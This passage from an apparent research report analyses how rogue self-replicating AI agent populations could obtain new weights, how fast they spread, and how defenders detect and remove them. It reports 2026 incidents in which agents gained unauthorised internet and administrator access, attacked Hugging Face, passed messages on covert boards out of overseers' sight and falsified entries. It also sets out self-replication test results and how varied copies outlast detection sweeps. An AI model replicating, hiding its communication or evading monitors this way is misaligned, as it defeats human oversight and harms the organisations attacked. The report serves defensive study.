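| *Hidden Clones*, across families | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, different models | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

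The corrected figure for five models is therefore between 0.3 and 0.6. All these studies used test questions, and two models that miss the same question might still respond differently to an attack or to the loss of a server. Some of the overlap could also come from faulty answer keys, but in the study of small models, an audit flagged only 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them made little difference. Kulveit asserts that most leading models are vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks. If so, the correction would also apply to the models' defences against those attacks.

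Average correlations between pairs of models may understate the chance that every model fails together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Still, a population spread over dozens of models might share more weaknesses than pairwise comparisons suggest.

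Shared ancestry accounts for part of the resemblance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture in a larger set of 349. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An agent that counted such a pair as two models would overestimate the variety of its models.

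Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance.

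Downloading the most capable models would therefore improve a population but tend to reduce its variation, because those models are the most likely to share one another's blind spots. This similarity would also matter for training. In 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's answers on tasks where the two differed more.

A population could try to choose a varied set of models, but there is little evidence yet on how well that works. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a test with groups of five models. Models within the 200 groups that scored highest on a measure of diversity gave the same wrong answer as each other slightly less often than models within equally capable groups. The difference was small enough to be chance under both of the counting methods used.

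## How quickly could new weights and tools be obtained?

Before a population can obtain new weights or a new tool, somebody has to publish a suitable file. An agent then has to find it, transfer it, test it and spread it to the other copies. These five steps take anywhere from milliseconds to months, and their times add up except where the agent can do two steps at once.

Speed matters most when somebody is attacking the population. Cadotte cites models of computer viruses in which containment depends on how fast responders act compared with the rate of new infections. Similarly, a rogue population with a shared flaw would have to replace the flawed part before defenders used the flaw against most copies.

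### Transfer times and memory

Transfer time is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 30 billion parameters (individual weights), stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 GB and downloads in 20 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, the speed of a good home connection. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at the same precision, and downloads in 11 hours at 100 Mbit/s or 67 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. A 50-kilobyte set of identity files takes four thousandths of a second at 100 Mbit/s.

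Real downloads can be somewhat larger than this arithmetic suggests. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has just over a trillion parameters and is more than 600 GB to download, according to Understanding AI. Downloading it would take at least 13 hours at 100 Mbit/s.

The agent also needs enough fast memory to hold the weights, plus some for the text it is working on. The 15 GB model fits on a 24 GB gaming graphics card, but the 500 GB model needs a data-centre server. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* lists four compatible Dell servers for another trillion-parameter model, all built around data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H200. Eight H200s, the usual number in one server, have 1,128 GB of memory in total.

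The largest open-weight models are outgrowing even that. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, two Chinese models had reached 1.6 trillion parameters before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and MiniMax was developing one with 2.7 trillion. At 4 bits each, 2.7 trillion parameters take up 1,350 GB.

An agent without enough memory for the weights could keep them on disk and read them as needed. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which is 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A disk that reads 5 GB a second would take about three seconds per token, so a task of 10,000 tokens would take about nine hours. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would speed this up, but probably not enough for an agent that has to respond to events.

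A population on cheap machines cannot run the largest models, however fast its connection, because the machines have too little memory. How much ability it loses depends on how good small models are. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier.

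An agent that rents its model avoids both limits. It can switch to a larger model without transferring any weights, as long as a provider accepts it as a customer.

### Finding, testing and spreading

Finding a file probably takes minutes, since public sites let users search by size, purpose and popularity. Choosing well among the results takes both time and skill. Nobody has measured how long it takes a rogue agent to find a file.

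Testing takes longer because one success proves little. Suppose the agent's present model completes a share *p*₁ of its tasks and the new model a share *p*₂. A standard formula gives the number of tasks on which to try each model:

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the old model completes half its tasks and the new one completes 80 per cent, the agent needs about 36 tasks. If each task takes 10 minutes and they run one after another, the new model finishes them in six hours. If the new model completes only 60 per cent, the agent needs about 384 tasks, which take 64 hours.

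A professional evaluation is larger but still affordable. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most 875 million tokens per model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on another test cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. At that rate, the full set would cost at most about $400. Running the attempts in parallel would shorten the test.

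An agent can't use extra computing power to find out sooner whether a server will still be running in a month. The agent could use a new model after a few hours of testing, but it would not yet know how the model affected its survival.

Once the agent has approved a file, its other copies can all download it from the public site at the same time, so spreading it takes about as long as the first transfer. If the site had removed the file, they would need another method, such as sending it to each other. At 1 Gbit/s, one server would take 46 days to send 500 GB to each of 999 other copies in turn. If every recipient also passed the file on, the number of copies that had it would double every 67 minutes and reach 1,000 in about 11 hours. Either way, the population would move about 500 terabytes, which might attract attention. A single server could send a 50-kilobyte note to all the other copies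 in a few seconds.

### Waiting for a release

Developers publish open-weight models often. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* covers ten models released between 27 January and 17 February 2026. In July, Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* picked out six from a single week. One of the six was an adapter rather than a whole model, and it makes a 27-billion-parameter model better at coding and using tools.

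New models that lead the field are rarer. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January and K2.6 on 20 April, according to Epoch AI. It announced K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July, and published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If K3's weights came out on 27 July, the gaps between releases were 83, 98 and 100 days. An agent that began looking at a random moment in that period would have waited an average of 47 days for the next release.

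Developers can take longer than Moonshot did to publish a model's weights after announcing it. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Meta released the weights of a stronger model in October, while two competitors, Reflection and Mistral, had announced scores but not yet published their weights.

Even the newest open-weight model trails the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag as the number of days since the release of the first closed model to reach the same score on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

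The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a new leader appears. If every leader started 64 days behind and kept its place for 94 days, the average lag would be 64 + 47 = 111 days. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

Estimates also vary with what the test measures:

- **Long tasks.** Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on how long a task models can complete. The length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long.
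- **Hacking.** AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a later model and a different index.
- **General ability, by an official US estimate.** CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. On AISI's hacking tasks, the same model was only five months behind.

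*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models to do well on public benchmarks, so the longer lag may be closer to what a rogue agent would experience on unfamiliar tasks.

How soon a rogue population could download a better model depends on its founder. If the founder was the best closed model and had escaped with its weights, every model available for download would be weaker for several months. The population might still have reason to use a weaker model to avoid a flaw in its own. If the founder was a year-old open-weight model, the population could find a better one immediately.

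The table lists the five times for a population of 1,000, assuming that every copy has suitable hardware and downloads the file itself. The times for finding and testing are illustrative.

| Stage | Text file, 50 KB | 30 billion parameters, 15 GB | 1 trillion parameters, 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, if a suitable one exists | None | None | None |
| Waiting, if it does not | Time to write one | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
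| Finding | Minutes | Up to an hour | Up to an hour |
| Transferring at 100 Mbit/s | 0.004 seconds | 20 minutes | 11 hours |
| Transferring at 1 Gbit/s | 0.0004 seconds | 2 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Testing | Minutes | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Spreading | Seconds | As for transferring | As for transferring |

For a text file, finding and testing take nearly all the time. For the small model, testing takes longest. At 100 Mbit/s, the large model takes longer to transfer than to test, but a server with enough memory to run it would usually have a faster connection, in which case testing takes longest. If no suitable model exists yet, waiting for one takes far longer than all the other steps combined.

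### How long inherited change takes

A population can also change without downloading anything, if one agent already has a useful variant and its descendants inherit it. Suppose there are *a* carriers of the variant, which each leave 2*w* copies, and *b* other agents, which each leave *w*. The next generation has 2*wa* carriers and *wb* others. The ratio of carriers to others therefore doubles each generation, from *a*/*b* to 2*a*/*b* in the first, whatever the value of *w*.

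*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) sets out the standard rule for selection, which gives the same result. A type's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. If the carriers' share is *x* and they are twice as fit as the rest, their new share is 2*x*/(1 + *x*), which doubles the odds.

With one carrier in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999. They reach even after log₂ 999, or just under 10, generations.

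| Generation | Share with the variant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

Leaving twice as many offspring is a very large advantage; with the 10 per cent advantage in the earlier example, the variant needed 73 generations. Even a variant with this larger advantage can disappear through bad luck at the start. If ordinary agents leave one copy on average, carriers leave two, and the numbers vary at random (following a Poisson distribution), the variant dies out about 20 per cent of the time. But an agent whose download fails can try again.

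Passing a file from copy to copy also takes 10 doublings to reach 1,000 agents, but each doubling takes only as long as a transfer. With inheritance, each doubling takes a whole generation, because an agent has to set up and pay for a new copy. At one generation a week, the variant takes 10 weeks to reach half the population, while waiting 47 days for a new model and then installing it takes about seven weeks. At one generation a day, inheritance takes 10 days, which is much faster than waiting for a release. Downloading is clearly faster when the file already exists, or when no member of the population has the useful trait.

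Harris warns that fitness may not rise when AI systems design their successors, since a successor may have little in common with its parent. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of making an unmodified copy of itself, the population comes to consist of the fittest programs it can reach. By analogy, a rogue population that kept some copies on the old model could fall back on them after a bad download.

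### Selection, learning and directed search

The 10-generation calculation leaves out learning. Lo and Zhao quantify how much inherited learning and agent-directed search speed up adaptation.

In each generation of the two-action model, there is a probability *p* that only the first action leaves offspring. Otherwise, only the second does. A lineage grows fastest when a share *p* of its members choose the first action. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time that action failed.

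Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a population is by the growth it loses. If a share *f* of its members choose the first action, the loss in expected logarithmic growth per generation is

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

They call this growth regret. In their numerical example, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one member in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. The regret starts at about 0.08, which means the population grows about 8 per cent less each generation than it could. They ran 200,000 simulations to find how long the regret takes to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value.

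| How the population adapts | Average generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, plus one new variant tested per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus ten new variants tested per generation | 3.9 |

With inherited learning, the members that are not yet well adapted close 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so for regret to fall to about a hundredth, the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its original size. That takes 22 generations, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. With directed search, each new variant also closes a random share of the gap, between zero and half.

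The assumptions favour search. Every variant moves in the right direction, though some barely move, and an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. A downloaded model could easily make an agent worse, and the agent would have to judge that for itself. Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation. In this example, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes at least 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation, which is not far below the 10 per cent they chose.

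The model doesn't include downloads, but it can be used to estimate their effect. A downloaded part that closed 90 per cent of the gap would cut the regret to about 1 per cent in one step, a reduction that would take 22 generations of learning. If only one download in five worked this well, and the agent recognised and discarded the rest, it would need five attempts on average. That would still be much faster than learning if each attempt took no longer than a generation.

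Testing variants can slow adaptation if each test takes too long. Lo and Zhao consider variants that an agent has to test one after another, each taking *c* times as long as a generation of learning. With *n* variants, the time needed to adapt is proportional to (1 + *cn*)/κ, where κ is the long-run rate at which regret falls. In their example, κ is 0.21 with learning alone and 0.82 with one variant per generation, so testing that variant saves time only if *c* is below about 2.9.

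The same comparison applies to waiting for a release. If a download would save 22 generations of learning and the average wait is 47 days, waiting is quicker only when a generation of learning takes more than about two days. In the model, agents that update their notes every day would have closed most of the gap before the new weights came out. Learning in the model can eventually reach the best behaviour, but a real agent's notes cannot supply an ability that its weights lack. A population that needs such an ability has to train its weights further or wait for somebody else to publish better ones.

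## Would acquisition be noticed?

An agent that obtains a new model nearly always relies on other people's equipment. A repository sends the file, a network carries it, and a host rents out the machine that runs it. Most of these companies keep records, so an acquisition would usually leave a trace. It is much less certain that anyone would recognise it, because ordinary customers download and run models all day.

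### What each observer can see

Downloading a public model attracts the least attention. The repository can record the file, the time and the account or internet address used, but not what the downloader does next. People download the most popular models on Hugging Face millions of times a month. If 1,000 rogue agents each downloaded a model with a million monthly downloads, the count would rise by 0.1 per cent. But 1,000 downloads would stand out for an obscure model that normally gets 50 a month.

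Copying weights between machines that an agent has broken into is easier to spot. In one test, agents copied a file of about 119 GB from one machine to the next, enough to fill a 1 Gbit/s connection for 16 minutes. Security experts commenting on the test in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

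This argument depends on the file being large and on somebody monitoring the network. A 15 GB model crosses the same connection in two minutes, and many routine backups are larger. An agent on a rented server can download a model from a public site, as the host's other customers do, without crossing a company network. The experts are probably right about an agent that spreads a large model by breaking into companies, but their argument applies much less to a population that rents its servers and runs small models.

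Running a model leaves a longer trace than downloading it. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice slow programs or a large electricity bill. A cloud host meters its graphics processors for billing, so it knows how heavily each customer uses them. But many customers rent these processors to run them around the clock, so heavy use is less likely than an unpaid bill to make the host investigate.

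If an agent rents its model, the model's provider is best placed to notice it. Each request contains text from the identity files that the copies share, so the provider can search all its accounts for that text and read what the agent is trying to do. The provider can't do this once the agent moves to an open-weight model on a server the agent controls. Some acquisitions would therefore make a population harder to detect, although a cloud host might notice a new customer who needs expensive hardware.

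The table adds payment firms, which see the money but not the work. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Observer | What it can see | What it cannot easily tell | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | File, time, account or internet address | What the downloader does with the file | Immediate record, but perhaps nobody looks |
| Network operator | Source, destination and size of a transfer | The contents, if encrypted | Minutes on a monitored network |
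| Cloud host | Customer's details, processor use, traffic | Whether a person or an agent is in charge | Days to weeks |
| Model provider | Full text of requests and replies | Who really controls the account | Minutes with automatic monitoring |
| Payment firm | Name, card, amount, seller | What the buyer does with the purchase | Weeks, if a card's owner complains |

Even an accurate test would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose rogue agents rent 100 of a million servers, and a test flags 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 99 rogue servers and 9,999 others, so about one alarm in 100 is real. If a second test is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 98 rogue servers and 100 others are flagged by both, so about half of the remaining alarms are real.

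Combining signals has also worked in practice. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to sort its security records, and several signals together revealed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The pace of activity can be one such signal, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

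### How long detection took in 2026

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem long before they understood it. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a note for other agents on 12 May, in Artifactory, a service that supplied test agents with software packages. Other agents added notes, turning the service into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and identified the message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue.

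The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator privileges, and they took the service offline and rebuilt it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the staff who wiped the board in the process did not know it existed. If so, they had not been told what the responders learned on 27 June. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the board's significance.

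The agents first acted against Hugging Face on 9 July and last acted on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but it still could not tell which model had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

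Two days later, a new alert led OpenAI to examine an outside account that its agents had used for storage. Responders found Hugging Face credentials there, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Each company had part of the evidence, and the match between their records showed that they were probably investigating the same event.

Harmless activity took longer to trace. OpenAI's agents also posted on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. According to tbreak, they first tried to edit a group of such wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A change that large was visible without automatic monitoring, and a moderator began deleting pages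 in June.

The moderator's deletions did not reveal who was responsible. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. OpenAI had known about it for weeks but had not announced it.

Anthropic found its own incidents only by searching old records. In its tests, Claude models attacked real organisations after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents in July, the earliest from April, according to Sophos. In August, staff checked some relevant transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that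 looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

| Activity | Began | First noticed | Traced to a developer's agents | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 11 days |
| Posts on DseWiki | 24 May | June | Late August, by outsiders | About 3 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | July | July | About 3 months |
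| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | August | About 7 months |

A rogue population might be found sooner than these delays suggest, because the tests ran without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. However, one monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

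It might also take longer. OpenAI and Anthropic had transcripts of what their agents did and thought, and nobody outside a rogue population would have such a complete record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leave out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave their victim a reason to investigate, but an agent that paid for its server and downloaded a public model would harm nobody.

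Even full records can be hard to interpret. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data omitted a small part of the activity. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified entries, all on a small scale.

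METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that did either would be less likely to appear on the list.

None of the groups in these incidents was a rogue population. The group that attacked Hugging Face grew because OpenAI started more test runs, not because its members set up and paid for copies of themselves, and many of the agents stopped when their runs ended on 12 July. The wiki posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, which the researchers took as evidence that OpenAI had shut the agents down (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Anthropic's incidents involved instances of Claude that each worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.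 A developer could end all this activity by stopping its own tests, but that would not stop agents that had found their own servers.

### One sign for every copy

After the news about DseWiki, volunteers found more of the agents' posts by looking for traits the agents shared. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) describes investigators who matched identical strings of text, similar usernames and questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. One German researcher gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and found new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

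The investigators' counts of extra sites ranged from just over 10 to 23. Many of the finds were small and unconfirmed, and volunteers usually couldn't tell from the posts who ran the agents. This kind of search also misses agents that don't show the known signs. "We have no idea how much is out there," said Sydney Von Arx, whose group had found the original wiki.

A population with one founder would be vulnerable to the same method, since its copies share a model and many habits. But a sign is useful for blocking only if few innocent users have it. A hash identifies a weights file exactly, yet if the founder runs on a popular open-weight model, thousands of businesses have the same file. An unusual sentence in the identity files would be a better sign, as long as the copies had not rewritten it. Blocking would be easiest if the founder had escaped with a company's secret weights, because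 nobody else outside the company should have them.

Variation among agents affects how well blocking works. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents are of a type that defenders easily recognise, and each sweep removes 95 per cent of them. The other 100 use a different model and different notes, and each sweep removes only 20 per cent of them. The survivors of both types double between sweeps.

| After sweep | Easily recognised | Hard to recognise | Total | Share hard to recognise |
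|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 45 | 80 | 125 | 64% |
| 2 | 5 | 128 | 133 | 97% |
| 3 | 0 | 205 | 205 | 100% |

A type shrinks only if its growth factor multiplied by the share that survives each sweep is below 1. That figure is 2 × 0.05, or 0.1, for the easily recognised type and 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, for the other. The second type therefore keeps growing, even though the first sweep removes seven agents in eight and looks like a great success. If all 1,000 agents had been easy to recognise, two sweeps would have left about five, and a third would probably have removed the rest.

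Cadotte compares this problem to medical treatment. Antibiotics can clear most of an infection but leave resistant bacteria that start the next one, and chemotherapy can shrink a tumour while drug-tolerant cells survive and cause a relapse. A fall in the number of bacteria or tumour cells is a poor measure of success unless somebody checks which ones survived.

Changing tactics does not always solve the problem. Cadotte shows that two sets of controls can each drive a population to extinction when used alone, yet let it grow when defenders alternate between them. For example, suppose that under one set, each type A agent leaves two copies of type B, and type B leaves none. Under the other set, the roles are reversed. Either set alone kills the population within two generations, but if the controls alternate and the population starts with the right type, it doubles every generation. Real controls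 are unlikely to combine this badly, but the example shows why testing each set separately is not enough.

OpenAI's removal of the agents' access and models was incomplete in several ways. Responders brought the rebuilt Artifactory online early on 6 July, and agents wrote the first message on a new board less than three days later. Those agents ran a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff believed they had shut down the whole family of models. On 29 July they found one more version, which had probably escaped notice because it had so little traffic.

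The agents were not leaving copies that inherited their differences, so none of this demonstrates natural selection. But it shows that a clean-up can miss the least visible part of a problem and leave behind something that later agents can use.

### Early action and its difficulties

Acting early matters because a growing population can outpace efforts to remove it. Suppose a population starts with one agent and doubles every week, and defenders can find and remove 500 agents a week. If they begin in week nine, the population has 512 members, and two weekly sweeps eliminate it. If they wait until week eleven, it has 2,048. The first sweep leaves 1,548, which double to 3,096 by the next, and the population keeps growing despite the weekly removals.

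An early population is also more uniform. If each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being a type that defenders can't recognise, a group of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. A group of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance, and a group of 5,000 less than 1 per cent. A founder effect therefore gives defenders an opportunity that shrinks as the population grows and its lineages download different models. If agents deliberately varied their copies, the opportunity would be shorter.

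Defenders' ability to use that opportunity depends on how long detection takes compared with the time between generations. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, counting from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access after the rebuild. In 12 days, a population that doubled daily would grow about 4,000-fold, while one that doubled weekly would little more than triple. Three months passed before outsiders traced the wiki posts, which would be enough time for about 13 weekly doublings, or roughly 8,000-fold growth.

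A small population also gives defenders less to find, and the first signs are ambiguous. After the alert of 27 June, a decision that looked reasonable had serious consequences. The responders had correctly identified the evaluation causing the trouble, and hacking tests are expected to produce odd network activity. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

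Defenders who act before they understand the whole problem may remove only the visible part, as happened with the rebuild of Artifactory on 5 and 6 July. In that case, waiting to investigate while the agents kept running would have been worse, because the agents already had internet access. Stopping the evaluation and then investigating would have delayed the test but would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

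Early removal may also have to continue indefinitely. If *k* new rogue agents arrive each generation, and each existing one leaves an average of *m* successors, with *m* below 1, the population settles at *k*/(1 − *m*). With 10 arrivals per generation and an *m* of 0.8, it settles at 50, although every lineage eventually dies out. Defenders could halve that number by halving the arrivals or by reducing *m* to 0.6.

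Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff are expected to pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A developer can tolerate false alarms because it owns the tests and can restart them. A cloud host that applied the same rule to the single test described earlier would cut off about 100 innocent customers for every rogue agent it stopped.

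## Does the agent's own ability set the limit?

A published model helps a rogue population only if some member can use it. An agent has to tell better models from worse ones, get the one it chooses running on a machine it controls, and fit it to its scaffold and purposes. If nobody has published what the population needs, an agent would have to make the improvement itself.

The best current models can run a downloaded model fairly reliably, and they can do some of the fitting. In tests they have been much worse at inventing improvements. There is little direct evidence on how well they choose which model to download.

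### Running somebody else's model

RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups from the UK AI Security Institute, is an early baseline. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether models could obtain money and computing power, copy weights out of a developer's systems, set up copies elsewhere and keep them running. The models dealt well with cloud providers but, according to the institute, struggled to set up copies on the rented computers and to keep their access. The institute also warned that a model could pass every part and still fail to complete the whole process.

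Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups, but it needed only one success in ten attempts to pass. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt passes about half the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the non-profit Palisade Research, cites later figures from the institute showing that measured self-replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

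Palisade tested the whole sequence from start to finish in an isolated network. A model had to get into a second machine, install a language model there with a scaffold and a prompt, and make sure it answered. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81 per cent) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33 per cent). These counts exclude refusals, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs.

Claude and GPT could not install their own weights, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those on company servers, so Palisade asked them to install Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. This part of the study is the nearest available test of a population that spreads by installing another model's weights. The Qwen models in the same study copied themselves, which shows only that an agent can move a model it already runs on.

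The steps at which runs failed are more informative than the totals.

| Model doing the work | Runs without refusal | Got into the target | Put the weights there | Got a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

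The older Claude models broke into the target every time but failed at the later steps, moving a large file and making the model run. That weakness largely disappeared within nine months. A rogue population that rents its servers doesn't have to break in anywhere, so performance on the later steps is a better guide to its prospects. Among runs that got into the target, Opus 4.6 completed 83 per cent and Qwen3.6-27B completed 57 per cent. These figures are not quite comparable, because Claude worked as a single agent and Qwen handed the copying to a second one.

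In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out that the Qwen weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. This is the closest any agent in the study came to acquiring new weights, but Palisade had already picked the model, so the agent changed only where it got the file.

When Opus 4.6 succeeds, the new agent runs on Qwen3.5-122B and is weaker than its parent. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in only 9 of its 47 runs, or 19 per cent. If Opus 4.6 made 100 attempts and every resulting copy made one, there would be 81 copies in the first generation, about 15 in the second and 3 in the third. For the population to grow, the Qwen copies would each need to make more than five attempts on average. A very capable founder therefore produces a very capable population only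 if it can bring its own weights or keep renting its model.

Palisade made the targets easy on purpose. Each had a single simple weakness, no defensive software and accessible login details, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Each also had suitable graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both powerful enough and poorly enough protected. The success rates therefore show that current models can install a model on a suitable machine, but they are very weak evidence of how many such machines a rogue agent could get.

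The copying worked repeatedly without human help. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four prepared machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy.

A population can also make up for unreliable members by trying again. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test in an isolated virtual network, using a model small enough to run on one graphics processor. Individual attempts were unreliable, but the copies kept retrying difficult machines until one succeeded. If ten independent attempts each have a 19 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent.

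Copies of one model may all fail for the same reason, so treating their attempts as independent may overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. If the model lacks a necessary skill, a thousand copies are not much more likely to succeed than one. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its runs in Palisade's test. If its true success rate had been 3.5 per cent or more, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of failing every run.

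### Small models on cheap machines

A population that could run on household devices would have far more machines to choose from. In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether this was possible. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already complete many of the individual steps of self-replication, but make mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model working on eight of nine types of hardware, so starting a model on unfamiliar equipment was not the main difficulty.

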